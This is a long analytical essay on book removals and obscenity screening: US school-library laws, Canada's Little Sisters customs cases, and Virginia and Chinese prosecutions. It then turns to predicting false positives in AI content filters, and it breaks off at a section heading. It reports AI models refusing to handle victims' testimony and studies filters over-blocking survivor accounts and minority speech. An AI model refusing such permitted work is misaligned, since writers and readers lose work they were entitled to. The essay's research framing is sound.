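Maya Angelou's memoir *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* (1969) tells how her mother's boyfriend raped her when she was eight and how she then stopped speaking for years. Objectors have tried for decades to have it removed from American schools. Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* (1970) is about a Black girl whose father rapes her. A Quebec judge had no doubt that extracts from it and other books met Canada's definition of child pornography.

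A 2023 Florida law lets parents and county residents object to any school library book that "depicts or describes sexual conduct". Schools must remove the book within five school days and keep it off the shelves until they resolve the objection. In *Penguin Random House v. Gibson* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described a high school senior in Volusia County who looked for *The Bluest Eye* and found it gone. *Shout*, a memoir by Laurie Halse Anderson that deals with sexual assault, was gone too. The court found that schools had removed such books over "fragments of their content", not because librarians had judged them unsuitable for children. It ruled largely for the publishers and authors who had sued. Florida appealed that December, as Jensen (2025) reported in *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now*.

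Utah's law lets a few school districts decide for the whole state. If three districts, or two districts and five charter schools, remove a book as "objective sensitive material", every public school must remove it. KSL's *13 books removed from all public school libraries in Utah* explains that the phrase covers content that meets the law's definition of pornographic or indecent. PEN America, a free-expression organisation for writers, reports in *Books Banned in Utah* that the rule applies regardless of a book's literary value and that nearly all the statewide removals began in two districts.

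The Utah list has 36 books, including *The Bluest Eye* and *A Stolen Life* by Jaycee Dugard, whose kidnapper abducted her at eleven and held her for eighteen years. In June 2026 the state added *Lucky*, Alice Sebold's memoir of her rape as a college student. It was the second memoir about surviving sexual abuse on the list, as Nesbitt (2026) noted in *Utah bans 35th book from public schools*. Schools might have had another reason to reconsider *Lucky*, because a New York judge had exonerated the man convicted of the rape. But Utah's law is about sexual content, so the state could have banned an entirely accurate memoir too.

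Pupils can still buy these books or borrow them elsewhere. In Utah, however, new state guidance stops them from bringing their own copies of listed books to school, according to PEN America's *Utah Prevents Students from Bringing Banned Books to School*.

### How PEN America counts removals

PEN America recorded 11,982 bans affecting 7,370 works in the 2025–26 school year, its highest total in five years of counting. The most frequently removed book, with 25 removals, was *Sold*, Patricia McCormick's novel about a girl trafficked into sexual slavery in India, as Italie (2026) reported in *PEN America*. Anderson's *Speak*, a novel about a teenager who falls silent after a rape, was also often banned. Texas accounted for more than 8,000 of the bans, according to Texas Public Radio's *PEN America reports record school book bans* (2026), so the national total largely reflects one state.

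*Facts & Fiction*, PEN America's most recent analysis of what removed books contain, reports that 724 of the 3,743 titles removed in 2024–25 (19%) contained sexual violence. Only 377 (10%) described consensual sex "on the page", meaning that the narration does not skip over it. These figures count against the common claim that the removed books are mostly pornography.

The figures do not show that schools removed the 724 titles because of the sexual violence. Many of the books may also have had gay characters, drug use or consensual sex, and a district may have objected to one of those. The figures also do not show that books about abuse face a higher risk of removal than others, because that would require knowing how common such books are on school shelves. The books were classified by staff, consultants and volunteer authors for PEN America, which campaigns against removals. Its description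 of the method does not report how often two readers agreed about the same book.

PEN America counts one ban for each title banned in a school district. If ten districts remove the same novel, it counts ten bans and one title, however many copies each district owned. School Library Journal's *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report* explains that the count includes books that schools withdraw while they review a complaint, and books that pupils can borrow only in certain grades or with a parent's permission. The American Library Association counts only permanent removals, and its latest annual figure was about 5,600.

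Defenders of the removals say that a book is not banned if a child can get it elsewhere. The Trump administration has repeatedly called book banning a "hoax", according to The Daily Beast's *More Than Half the Books Banned Last Year Have This in Common* (2025). Critics of the word "ban" have a point, since few people would call a permission slip a ban. But a dispute about what to call the restrictions gives no reason to doubt that schools imposed them. Withdrawals during a review also belong in any study of errors, because in Florida a single objection is enough to cause one. PEN America's total may be too low as well as too high. It relies on public reports, and the director of the count told Publishers Weekly, in *U.S. Faces Expanded and Escalated Book Censorship, PEN America Reports*, that it would not catch everything.

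### Rules that depend on the presence of a sexual act

Iowa's law is the simplest example of how testimony about abuse comes to be treated as pornography. It bars from school libraries "any material with descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", and another part of the state code lists six categories of act. A librarian applying the law to Angelou's memoir only has to check whether the book describes one of those acts. Because it does, the librarian must remove it, just as they would an erotic novel. A romance that implies sex without describing it can stay.

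A reader can tell the memoir from the erotic novel by how the narrator regards the act, what it does to the child, and what the rest of the book is about. These differences are mostly outside the passage that triggers the rule, and Iowa's wording makes them irrelevant. The rule may even restrict testimony more than romance, because a novelist can imply a love scene without describing it, while a survivor often has good reason to say exactly what happened.

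The rule is overbroad but not vague, at least if its purpose is to keep pornography away from children, so even a perfectly careful librarian would remove Angelou's book every time. The rule is also simple enough to automate easily, and one Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its books. AI models have sometimes refused to work with victims' testimony, possibly because they respond to the same surface features that the rule targets.

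PEN America says that stories of rape and abuse are "not sexual but violent", and criticises people who ignore the difference. This is right about Angelou and Morrison but too simple as a general rule, because some writers describe rape in order to arouse. Prosecutors believed that Fletcher's subscribers read her stories for that reason. A law that exempted every depiction of sexual violence would exempt such material too. To separate it from testimony, someone has to judge how the whole work treats the act. The obscenity test requires that judgment, which involves expert evidence, long trials and verdicts that are hard to predict.

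### Choosing books by age

Defenders of these laws can argue that a school has limited shelf space and a duty to children of different ages, so it can leave out a book without calling it worthless. A parent can think *The Bluest Eye* a masterpiece and still not want an eight-year-old to find it in the school library. This is a better argument than the claim that the books are pornography. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books* (2026), the Supreme Court divided in 1982 over whether schools may remove books for the views they express, but all nine justices accepted that schools may remove books unsuited to pupils' ages.

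The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals relied on similar reasoning in April 2026, when it lifted a preliminary order against Iowa's law. The court treated the school library as part of the curriculum, so restrictions need only be reasonably related to legitimate educational concerns. The judges counted the law's precise list of sex acts in its favour, because librarians would not have to decide for themselves what counts as a sex act. They also noted that students could still get a removed book elsewhere. The publishers and a group of students asked the full court to rehear the cases (op de Beeck, 2026, *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court*).

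The ruling is about what the Constitution allows, and a lawful rule can still remove many books that its purpose gives no reason to remove. The argument from age best supports rules that distinguish between ages. Iowa's law bars descriptions of sex acts for six-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds alike, although it defines "age-appropriate" by what suits particular age groups. In Utah, *Living Dead Girl*, a novel about an abducted and abused fifteen-year-old, had been available to pupils in grades seven to eleven before the districts removed it, according to KSL NewsRadio (2024). The statewide rule overrode a choice the schools had already made by age.

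Whether a removal is a false positive therefore depends on the reason for it. A primary school that leaves out Dugard's memoir because its pupils are too young has made no error, whatever the book's merit. But a state that takes the same memoir away from seventeen-year-olds as "pornographic or indecent" has misclassified it.

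## Gay and lesbian books seized at the Canadian border, and later cases

Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium, a Vancouver bookshop, mainly sold gay and lesbian books and imported most of them from the United States. From the 1980s on, Canadian customs officers held many of its parcels on suspicion of obscenity. The shop sued, and a two-month trial in 1994 produced a detailed record of how the officers worked, including how often colleagues overruled them. The case concerned Canada's general ban on obscenity, which is separate from its law on sexual material about minors.

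### How customs officers screened books

The customs tariff barred any book that was obscene under the Criminal Code, meaning that one of its dominant characteristics was "the undue exploitation of sex". In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court interpreted that phrase to cover material likely to cause more harm than the Canadian community would tolerate.

Any of about 4,000 officers could decide that a book met this definition. Justice Frank Iacobucci described the process in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Little Sisters Book & Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000). The Customs Act did not require the officer to hear from the importer, give reasons or even read the book. At busy crossings, specialists handled suspect material, but customs staff generally disliked the work, and managers usually reassigned the specialists after three to six months.

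Officers had an internal memorandum, D9-1-1, and a binder of pictures of previously seized material to guide them. Until September 1994, the memorandum treated every depiction of anal sex as obscene. Government lawyers had told Customs in March 1992 that no court decision supported this, but Customs dropped the rule only days before the trial. The rule applied to couples of any kind, but in practice it was bound to affect books for gay men most.

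An inspector at the Vancouver mail centre testified that she rarely needed to read a whole book. She flipped through it for the gist and prohibited it once she found three passages with forbidden content. Her method did not follow the whole-book rule from the *Lady Chatterley's Lover* case. Several officers said they did not try to assess literary merit, and one had not recognised Marguerite Duras as a major French novelist. Officers also detained a prize-winning novel by the Canadian writer Jane Rule and released it only because a supervisor happened to know her name.

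### Reviews, and who had to prove what

An importer who disagreed had 90 days to ask for a review by a more senior official, which took up to three and a half months. One former reviewer said his training on obscenity had consisted of five to ten hours with his predecessor and a day at the department's Prohibited Importations Directorate. A second review, at the directorate, could take more than a year, and only then could the importer go to court. Many importers never reached court. The trial judge found that the customs forms were hard to understand and that importers gave up partly because nobody had clearly explained their rights. The civil liberties association BCCLA (1999) cited these findings in its written argument to the Supreme Court.

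The importer also had to prove that a book was not obscene, and so lost if the evidence was evenly balanced. The shop had to show that the book would not cause intolerable harm, often without knowing which passages had worried the officer. Canadian importers had had this burden of proof for decades. Until 1958 they could not appeal at all, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Denied Entry*.

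Even so, the shop won many of its reviews. Since 1984, officers had detained 261 titles on their way to Little Sisters, 77 of them more than once, and had released 62 after a first examination. The shop asked for a first review of 210 prohibitions and won 28. It took 150 to a second review and won 46, and it won its only appeal to a court. The trial judge, Justice Smith, put the error rates at roughly 20% for the first review and 30% for the second, although 28 out of 210 is 13%. Together the two reviews reversed 74 of the 210 prohibitions, or about 35%. Smith concluded that errors on this scale suggested "systemic causes".

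The true share of false positives among those 210 was probably higher, because the reviewers worked for the same department and the shop had to prove its case. The figures leave out obscene books that officers let through, so they don't measure how well the screening worked overall.

### The evidence that officers singled out the shop

During the years covered by the trial, officers in British Columbia inspected virtually every shipment of books and magazines to Little Sisters. Justice Ian Binnie, writing for the Supreme Court majority, noted that the government had not claimed to watch shops selling hard-core heterosexual pornography in the same way. He found no evidence that erotica for gay and lesbian readers was obscene more often than erotica for straight readers, or that this shop was likely to break the law. The Court held unanimously that Customs had violated the shop's rights to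 free expression and equality.

The most telling evidence came from an experiment in which a general bookshop, Duthie Books, ordered several titles that Customs had prohibited when Little Sisters imported them. Duthie Books placed the order at Little Sisters' request and gave identical shipping instructions. Customs inspected the books and let them through. The titles and the definition of obscenity were the same for both shops, so it is hard to blame the definition for the different outcomes.

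The experiment's weakness was that officers who decide erratically will let through some previously stopped books on a second attempt, whoever orders them. Sending the same titles to both shops at the same time would have been a stricter test. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because officers inspected nearly all of one shop's parcels and detained 77 titles repeatedly.

Customs treated famous books more carefully. It had attracted bad publicity for detaining Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses*, so it approached the publisher of Bret Easton Ellis's *American Psycho* about checking that novel in advance. Senior officials reviewed it and allowed it in. Iacobucci did not object to the result, but thought similar care could have prevented many of the mistakes Customs made with Little Sisters.

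The shop lost more than the confiscated books. One American distributor stopped supplying it in September 1994, complaining that Customs held every shipment for months and that books came back damaged or not at all. Janine Fuller, who worked at the shop, testified that staff had begun to guess what an officer would think of a book before ordering it. Counts of seizures do not include books that staff decided not to order for this reason.

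### Why six judges kept the law and three would have struck it down

Binnie and five other judges attributed the problem to how Customs had run the system. The customs law made no distinction between gay and straight material, and Binnie wrote that "the neutral law was found to have been implemented in a discriminatory fashion". He contrasted it with the law in an earlier case, *R. v. Bain*, which gave prosecutors more than four times as many chances as the accused to exclude jurors. Because that law was unequal as written, a promise to use it fairly could not make it constitutional. Parliament had also given the government power to issue detailed customs regulations, and the minister could have ordered better training, deadlines and guidance at any time.

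The majority changed the law on one point. It ended the requirement that importers prove a book was not obscene, which the government had not tried to justify, so whoever alleges obscenity must now prove it. Binnie declined, "with some hesitation", to order specific reforms, because the evidence was six years old and the government said it had already fixed the problems. In Xtra's *Little Sister's still needs a babysitter*, Fuller called the ruling "an incredible indictment" of Customs, but officers kept their power to stop books.

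Iacobucci, writing for himself and two other judges, would have struck down the ban on importing obscene books until Parliament wrote a better one. He agreed that the definition of obscenity was sound and that the statute did not itself discriminate, but he objected to the procedure. Parliament had designed the system to sort ordinary goods into tariff classes, and had not provided for a hearing or required officials to consider a work's merit. He thought the law was inadequate because it made no reasonable effort to ensure that officials would apply it properly, even if good officials could.

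Iacobucci and Binnie drew different conclusions from *R. v. Morgentaler*, the 1988 decision that struck down Canada's abortion law. Some of the delays in getting abortions arose because hospitals had chosen to set low quotas or had no committee to approve them. Iacobucci pointed out that the Court had still attributed these delays to the law. Binnie replied that Parliament itself had written the cumbersome committee procedure into the abortion law, whereas the Customs Act left the details open.

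None of the nine judges blamed the definition of obscenity, so their disagreement was narrower than a choice between bad rules and bad officers. The majority better explains the unequal treatment, because a neutral definition cannot account for Duthie Books receiving titles that Little Sisters could not. Iacobucci better explains the skimming and the slow reviews, which the statute allowed and which could have harmed any importer. *The Little Sisters Case, Administrative Censorship, and Obscenity Law*, by the law professor Ryder, discusses the customs system as a form of "prior restraint", in which officials block a work before any court has ruled on it.

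The memorandum's rule on anal sex was overbroad internal guidance. An officer who followed it perfectly would still have stopped lawful books. Neither explanation fits this part of the problem very well, because Parliament did not write the rule and the officers who applied it were following their department's instructions.

### Renewed seizures and the 2007 judgment

On 5 July 2001, less than seven months after the ruling, Customs detained another eight titles on their way to the shop. It released four within a month. Little Sisters contested the bans on two comics anthologies and later on two more books from another shipment. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada* (2007) records testimony from Anne Kline, the official with the final say on obscenity before a case went to court. She could not recall ever allowing an appeal because of artistic merit.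 She also had not looked at the written arguments the shop had sent to an earlier reviewer.

The shop now wanted a court to examine whether Customs had reformed, but it had run out of money. It asked for advance costs, an order making the government pay some of its legal bills before the case was decided. Xtra's *Customs gets away with it* recounted that a British Columbia judge, Justice Bennett, granted the order in June 2004 and an appeal court reversed her in February 2005. On 19 January 2007 the Supreme Court refused the money by seven votes to two.

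The majority reserved such orders for "rare and exceptional" cases and thought that a dispute over four books did not qualify. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Little Sisters Refused Advance Costs to Battle Canada Customs* (2007) explains that the majority also thought the wider inquiry would matter to the public only if Little Sisters won. Binnie, who in 2000 had left open whether Customs had fixed its problems, dissented and argued that the public had an interest in finding out, whatever the answer. Justice Louis LeBel had voted in 2000 to strike the law down because he did not trust administrative reform to fix it, but in 2007 he co-wrote the judgment refusing to fund an inquiry into that reform.

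The judges in the two cases interpreted a high rate of reversals differently. Smith treated it as a sign that the first screeners were making systematic mistakes. The 2007 majority thought Customs' readiness to overturn its own detentions supported its claim to have examined the remaining books fairly. Both interpretations can be right, since a careful reviewer may correct a careless screener, but the importer still has to wait for the book during the review.

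Today's guidance puts more emphasis on importers' rights. The Canada Border Services Agency, which now does this work, tells staff in its policy on obscene material that unreasonably detaining items that are not obscene infringes those rights. Under a separate procedure, officers search a database of earlier decisions for an exact match to a suspect title. This should reduce the inconsistency that Duthie Books exposed, but a wrong decision in the database could also lead officers to stop the same book again.

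### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

Bennett wrote in her 2004 ruling that statistics showed 70% of Customs "detentions" to be gay and lesbian material, and called this "some evidence of continual targeting". The Supreme Court of Canada quoted the passage in 2007. Critics of Customs often cite the figure as the share of seizures that were gay and lesbian material. Detentions include items that officers later released, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the material Customs finally banned was gay and lesbian. The passage also doesn't explain who classified the items or what counted as gay and lesbian.

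Binnie compared the figure with one from the first case, in which material for gay audiences at times made up as much as 75% of what officers detained and examined. Gay people were said to make up less than 10% of the population. He thought a real reform would have lowered the share more. The majority replied that a high proportion was not in itself evidence of targeting.

The majority was right on this narrow point, because detentions should be compared with the gay and lesbian share of the sexually explicit material crossing the border, not with the share of gay people in the population. Suppose importers bring in 10,000 explicit items and officers detain 1,000, of which 700 are gay or lesbian. If 7,000 of the imports are gay or lesbian, officers detain 10% of those and 10% of the rest, so there is no difference in treatment. If only 2,000 are, officers detain 35% of the gay and lesbian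 items and less than 4% of the others.

A large gap in detention rates could arise because officers open one shop's parcels more often, judge the contents more harshly, or both. To tell which, a researcher would need each group's inspection rate and its detention rate among inspected items with similar content. Independent readers could then judge which detained items met the legal definition. If the screening were biased, lawful gay books would be detained more often than comparable lawful straight ones. Researchers can make the same comparison when they measure the errors of AI filters on minority speech.

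Without such figures, the 70% is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of bias. The Duthie Books experiment involved far fewer books, but it is better evidence because it held the content constant.

### Uneven enforcement and rules aimed at a group

The seizures at the Canadian border count as false positives because the law's stated purpose was to prevent harm, and officers stopped gay and lesbian books that were harmless. If a government instead sets out to suppress gay writing, an official who seizes a harmless gay novel has applied the policy correctly. Critics would then be objecting to the policy itself, and more accurate screening would only make it more effective. Two recent disputes show how hard it can be to tell these two kinds of case apart.

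In 2022 Tommy Altman, a Republican candidate for Congress, asked a court in Virginia Beach to declare two books obscene. One was *Gender Queer*, a memoir in comics form by Maia Kobabe about growing up nonbinary and asexual. The other was *A Court of Mist and Fury*, a fantasy novel by Sarah J. Maas with a heterosexual romance. Virginia law allowed any citizen to bring such a case. In May Judge Pamela Baskervill found probable cause to consider both books obscene for unrestricted viewing by minors.

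The judge dismissed both petitions on 30 August. She ruled that they had not alleged facts that would make the books obscene under the statute. She also ruled that the statute was unconstitutional, because it allowed a court to restrain a book's distribution in advance and presumed that sellers knew the book was obscene even if nobody had told them about the case. Her finding in May was at most a provisional false positive, which she corrected in about three and a half months.

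The law was neutral between gay and straight books, and Altman's second target was a heterosexual romance, which is some evidence that he didn't object only to queer books. But a neutral law can still fall unevenly, even if the judge treats every book alike, because a court that waits for complaints reviews mainly the books that complainants dislike. *Gender Queer* was among the most frequently challenged books in American libraries at the time.

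The Chinese cases involve danmei, a genre of fiction about romance between men, written and read mostly by women. In 2024 police in Anhui province detained authors who had published explicit stories on Haitang, a Taiwan-based website, and courts sentenced some of them to prison. In 2025 police in the north-western city of Lanzhou pursued more writers. A lawyer for one of them told the BBC that police had arrested at least 30 since February, nearly all of them women in their twenties.

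China's criminal law bans selling obscene material of any kind and exempts works of artistic value. But a 1988 regulation on obscene publications specifically lists obscene depictions of homosexual acts, grouping them with "other" sexual perversions. Police who detain an author for explicit gay scenes are therefore applying the rule as intended. Anyone who rejects the rule will consider her punishment unjust, but it is not a false positive. Treating a danmei novel with no sex in it as obscene would be a false positive.

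Critics in China suspected that local police made the arrests for money, because police could pursue authors in other provinces and collect fines and forfeited earnings. The wording of the regulation doesn't prove that hostility to gay fiction was the motive. It would help to know whether police also pursued writers who earned similar sums from equally explicit heterosexual fiction. If they didn't, money would be a poor explanation.

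## What the cases predict for AI, and how far the comparison holds

Police, customs officers and school districts made similar mistakes under quite different rules. If the mistakes came from what the rules covered and what officials stood to lose, AI systems that screen text under similar rules should make them too. Five predictions follow, any of which could turn out to be wrong. All concern false positives, as independent readers would judge them.

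### Text that reports or condemns abuse

AI systems will wrongly block permitted text more often when it reports or condemns abuse. A classifier that scores one passage at a time can use no more context than a librarian applying Iowa's ban on descriptions of sex acts, which covers both Maya Angelou's memoir and erotic novels. Court judgments and newspaper reports of trials pose the same difficulty, because they also state plainly what someone did to a child.

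A raw count of errors could mislead because most permitted texts about abuse may be reports or condemnations. The 70% figure for Canadian customs detentions can mislead in the same way. A fair test compares how often systems wrongly block testimony about abuse with how often they wrongly block permitted text that is equally explicit but about something else, such as a sex-education leaflet. If the rate for testimony is no higher, the prediction is wrong.

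The test also needs to include texts that violate the rule. A system that let through anything containing a sentence of condemnation would never block a memoir, but it would also let through a story written to arouse if the author added such a sentence.

### Subject, vocabulary and minority speech

A rule based on subject or vocabulary will wrongly block more minority speech than comparable majority speech. The Canadian customs memorandum's rule on anal sex is one example. Similarly, a ban on a particular insult stops a gay writer who uses the word as a reclaimed slur (an insult that members of a group use among themselves without hostility) but hardly affects writers who never use the word.

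Errors can come from how a rule is enforced as well as how it is worded. In the Little Sisters case, the Canadian Supreme Court blamed enforcement. A classifier could pick up a similar bias from its training examples if the people who labelled them judged gay love scenes more harshly than straight ones.

Researchers could separate the two causes by testing the same matched texts under two rules, one that lists forbidden words and subjects and one that is based on harm or intent. If the first rule produces no gap in errors between the groups, the prediction is wrong. If both rules produce equally large gaps, minority speech is misjudged more often, but the wording of the rule is not the reason.

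### Merit exceptions at the first screening

Exceptions for artistic or educational merit will help authors on appeal but make little difference at the first screening. Merit came up late in the legal cases, if at all, and judging it takes time, some knowledge of books and usually the whole work. Anne Kline's testimony about Canadian customs appeals suggests that even an internal review may come too early for merit to be considered.

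Of the five predictions, this one is probably the most likely to fail for AI. A language model can read a 250-page novel faster than a customs inspector can flip through it, and it may have learned what critics wrote about the book. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same rule with and without a merit exception. If the exception sharply reduces wrongful blocks of serious novels at the first screening, without letting through many more real violations, the legal pattern does not carry over. An exception that helps only when someone reviews the decision would not help users of a chatbot whose maker offers no review.

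### Blocking when in doubt

Whoever screens content first will block it when in doubt if letting prohibited content through is worse for them than blocking permitted content. A short calculation shows how much doubt is enough to make them block.

Let p be the probability that a text violates the rule, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a false negative. Blocking is a mistake only if the text is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_fp. Letting the text through is a mistake only if it violates the rule, so the expected cost of that is p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

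(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), so the screener should block when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 0.001, and the screener should block a text that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

A threshold that low can be reasonable, since many people would accept a large number of wrongly blocked stories to stop one image of a real child's abuse. But a screener weighs its own losses and not everyone's. Suppose a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm to a company through lost business and another 9 to the writer. Counting both would raise the threshold from 0.001 to about 0.01. A company's threshold can also be too high if the company doesn't bear the full harm that a miss does to a victim.

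American free-speech law deliberately favours the opposite mistake, leaving some unlawful speech unpunished. Its doctrine of "chilling effects" concerns lawful speech that people withhold because they fear punishment. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, traced the doctrine to courts' inevitable errors and to "our preference for a particular type of error" (quoted in Seltzer 2010, *Free Speech Unmoored in Copyright's Safe Harbor*). In the formula, courts set C_fp high, while a company that fears scandal or prosecution sets C_fn high.

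According to Seltzer, how much a law chills a speaker depends on the chance of wrongful enforcement, the cost of a defence and the severity of the punishment. Courts rarely measure this effect. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that judges can strike down an overbroad law without evidence that it has silenced anyone. The doctrine is therefore a good reason to look for self-censorship, but it doesn't show how much there is.

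Companies that carry other people's speech have a particular reason to set a low threshold. Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, argued that an internet provider earns little from one more customer but can lose a great deal from a penalty, so dropping a troublesome website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. A cautious provider may drop the site even when the expected loss is no greater than the expected gain, which would put its real threshold below the formula's. Kreimer thought providers were likely to make errors such as mistaking a family photo album for child pornography or an AIDS-prevention site for obscenity.

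Copyright provides a well-documented example. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a complaint. In October 2008, a few weeks before the presidential election, broadcasters complained that John McCain's campaign advertisements on YouTube used their news footage. The clips were less than ten seconds long, and Seltzer considers them a clear case of lawful use. YouTube removed the videos without examining the legal claim, and declined the campaign's request for a legal review of such complaints. The videos stayed offline for more than a week. YouTube lost very little by removing them, and would have faced some risk of a lawsuit over somebody else's video if it had kept them up.

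That law rewards removal more directly than most, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Most research on excessive removal also concerns copyright, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) notes, probably because researchers have far more data on it. Regulators can add to the pressure to remove content by counting only removals. Balkinization's *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) criticised the European Commission for treating rising removal rates as progress, although those rates don't show how many removals were correct.

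Platforms don't block too much of every kind of content. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that people had reported as hate speech. It overturned 70% of them, Euronews (2026) reported. Because someone had disputed each of those decisions, the figure is weak evidence about the average post, but it is evidence against the idea that companies always err on the side of removal. The result fits the formula if leaving up a single hateful comment does a platform little harm. Sexual material involving minors is different, because failing to remove it can bring criminal liability and a public scandal.

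This flexibility could make the prediction impossible to refute, since anyone can explain any level of blocking by changing how serious they assume a miss to be. Researchers therefore have to rank subjects by how serious a miss would be before they look at the errors, for example by using the legal penalties a company faces. The prediction is wrong if systems need just as much evidence of a violation before blocking on the most dangerous subjects as on the least dangerous.

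### Why most blocks can be wrong even when the classifier is accurate

The number of wrongful blocks also depends on the base rate, the share of material that violates the rule. In an invented example, a classifier screens one million texts, of which 100 violate the rule. It catches 95% of the violations and flags 0.1% of the other texts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
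| Harmless texts | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

About 91% of the flags are wrong, although the classifier correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless texts unflagged. Both figures are accurate, so a company could publish the 99.9% and a critic the 91%. If 10,000 of the million texts were violations, the same classifier would flag 9,500 of them and 990 harmless texts, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

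The company might still be justified in using the classifier in the original example. If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the five misses and 1,000 wrongful blocks together do about as much harm as 6,000 wrongful blocks, whereas letting everything through would do as much harm as 99,900. The average flagged text has a 9% chance of being a violation, far above the threshold of 0.1%.

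A low overall error rate also can't show whether errors are concentrated on one group of writers. Suppose that 2,000 of the million texts are survivors' accounts and that half of the wrongful flags are on those accounts. The classifier then blocks a quarter of them, even though its error rate on all harmless text is still 0.1%.

### Errors that nobody contests

People will contest only a small share of wrongful blocks, so known cases will undercount the errors. Many Canadian importers gave up before reaching a court, and decisions by private companies can be even harder to challenge. Kreimer observed that often neither the speaker nor the audience knows that a company has stopped a message. Keller, who studies platforms' legal duties, writes that we cannot know what other needless deletions went unnoticed.

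Contested cases also differ from uncontested ones. The standard explanation comes from Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1982). As Klerman and Lee explain the theory in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, each side in a lawsuit estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. The case goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than the extra cost of a trial, measured as a share of the damages at stake. Otherwise both sides do better by settling.

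In this model, the two sides disagree most about cases close to the legal line. A plaintiff who thinks the facts fall exactly on the line puts the chance of winning at 50%, and a defendant who reads the facts slightly differently may put it at 16%. When the facts look very weak for the plaintiff, the same difference in reading gives estimates of about 2% and 0.1%. The sides nearly agree about the clear case, so they settle it, and only the close case is likely to reach a judge.

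Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. According to Klerman and Lee, most studies have found other rates, but the evidence that trials are unrepresentative is much stronger. In one study they describe, medical experts read the files of malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, so verdicts alone would make doctors look more careful than they were.

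The bias doesn't always run in the same direction. In thirteenth-century English private prosecutions, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases that went to trial, and 37% in cases the parties had tried to settle. A study of New York injury claims found little selection. No standard adjustment can therefore correct a record of court cases.

The theory concerns suits for money and fits censorship cases only loosely. A prosecutor who doubts a case against a novel may drop it, which removes a clear false positive from the record. An author with a good defence may also plead guilty because she can't face a trial, as Karen Fletcher may have done. Klerman and Lee still think win rates can support some conclusions, for instance when researchers compare decision-makers or track changes over time. Similarly, the 35% of customs prohibitions that Little Sisters overturned is probably more useful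 for comparison with another shop's figure than as an estimate of how often officers were wrong.

Large platforms have a similar problem on a bigger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, which amounts to nearly 50 million admitted errors. The Commission gives no total for all decisions, so we can't tell what share users appealed. The 30% also doesn't apply to decisions that nobody appealed, because users are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong.

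Far fewer disputes reach an outside body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed cases. Not every reversal means the body found an error. Appeals Centre Europe says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms often fail to hand over the disputed content, especially after suspending an account, and that it then rules for the user by default. An appeal record can therefore miss most errors, and some of the decisions it shows as overturned may have been right.

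A company could test the prediction with its own logs. It would draw a random sample of blocks, ask independent readers which ones were wrong, and check how many of those had led to a complaint. If most had, the known cases would be a fairly good guide after all. This method would still miss users who had stopped asking because they expected a refusal.

### How an AI company differs from a state

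Yvan Godbout faced a minimum of a year in prison, while a user whose request is refused by a chatbot usually loses a few minutes. Fear of punishment is a large part of what chills speech, so a single refusal should deter writers much less than a single prosecution. A user can also try another company's model, although this helps less if the leading companies adopt similar rules.

A company has freedoms that a government lacks. It can decline to produce erotica, much as a bookshop can decline to stock it, and a refusal under such a policy is not a false positive even if it irritates a novelist. The comparison with the legal cases works best when a company says it allows serious fiction or survivors' writing but its system blocks them.

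It also matters who writes the text. A customs officer examines a book someone else wrote, whereas a model has to write the scene a user requests. This could push the company's threshold either way. Kreimer's internet provider gains little from what its customers publish, but an AI company sells the writing itself, so refusals can drive away paying users. But the AI company can't say that someone else produced an illegal story, so failing to block one does the company more harm.

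A model also has less evidence to go on. Godbout's publisher could point to a complete novel, but a novelist asking a model for one chapter may have only an outline, and the model can't check whether the person is a novelist. So it may be reasonable for a model to refuse a scene that an officer would allow in a finished book. The legal cases are a closer guide to classifiers that scan text people have already written, and to transformation tasks, in which a user supplies an existing text for the model to translate, summarise or otherwise rework.

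Scale makes AI errors more serious and easier to study. One Canadian customs officer might pass a book that another had seized. A company can apply one model to millions of requests, so a systematic error affects everyone who makes similar requests. But researchers can also send a model the same passage a thousand times, changing one word at a time, a test they couldn't run on a customs officer.

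Companies can also correct a model by retraining it, without waiting for a legislature or a court. But how well this works depends on which errors they hear about. If journalists and regulators report misses while most users who are wrongly refused say nothing, a company that trains on the reports it receives will make its model stricter.

### Poor reading as a rival explanation

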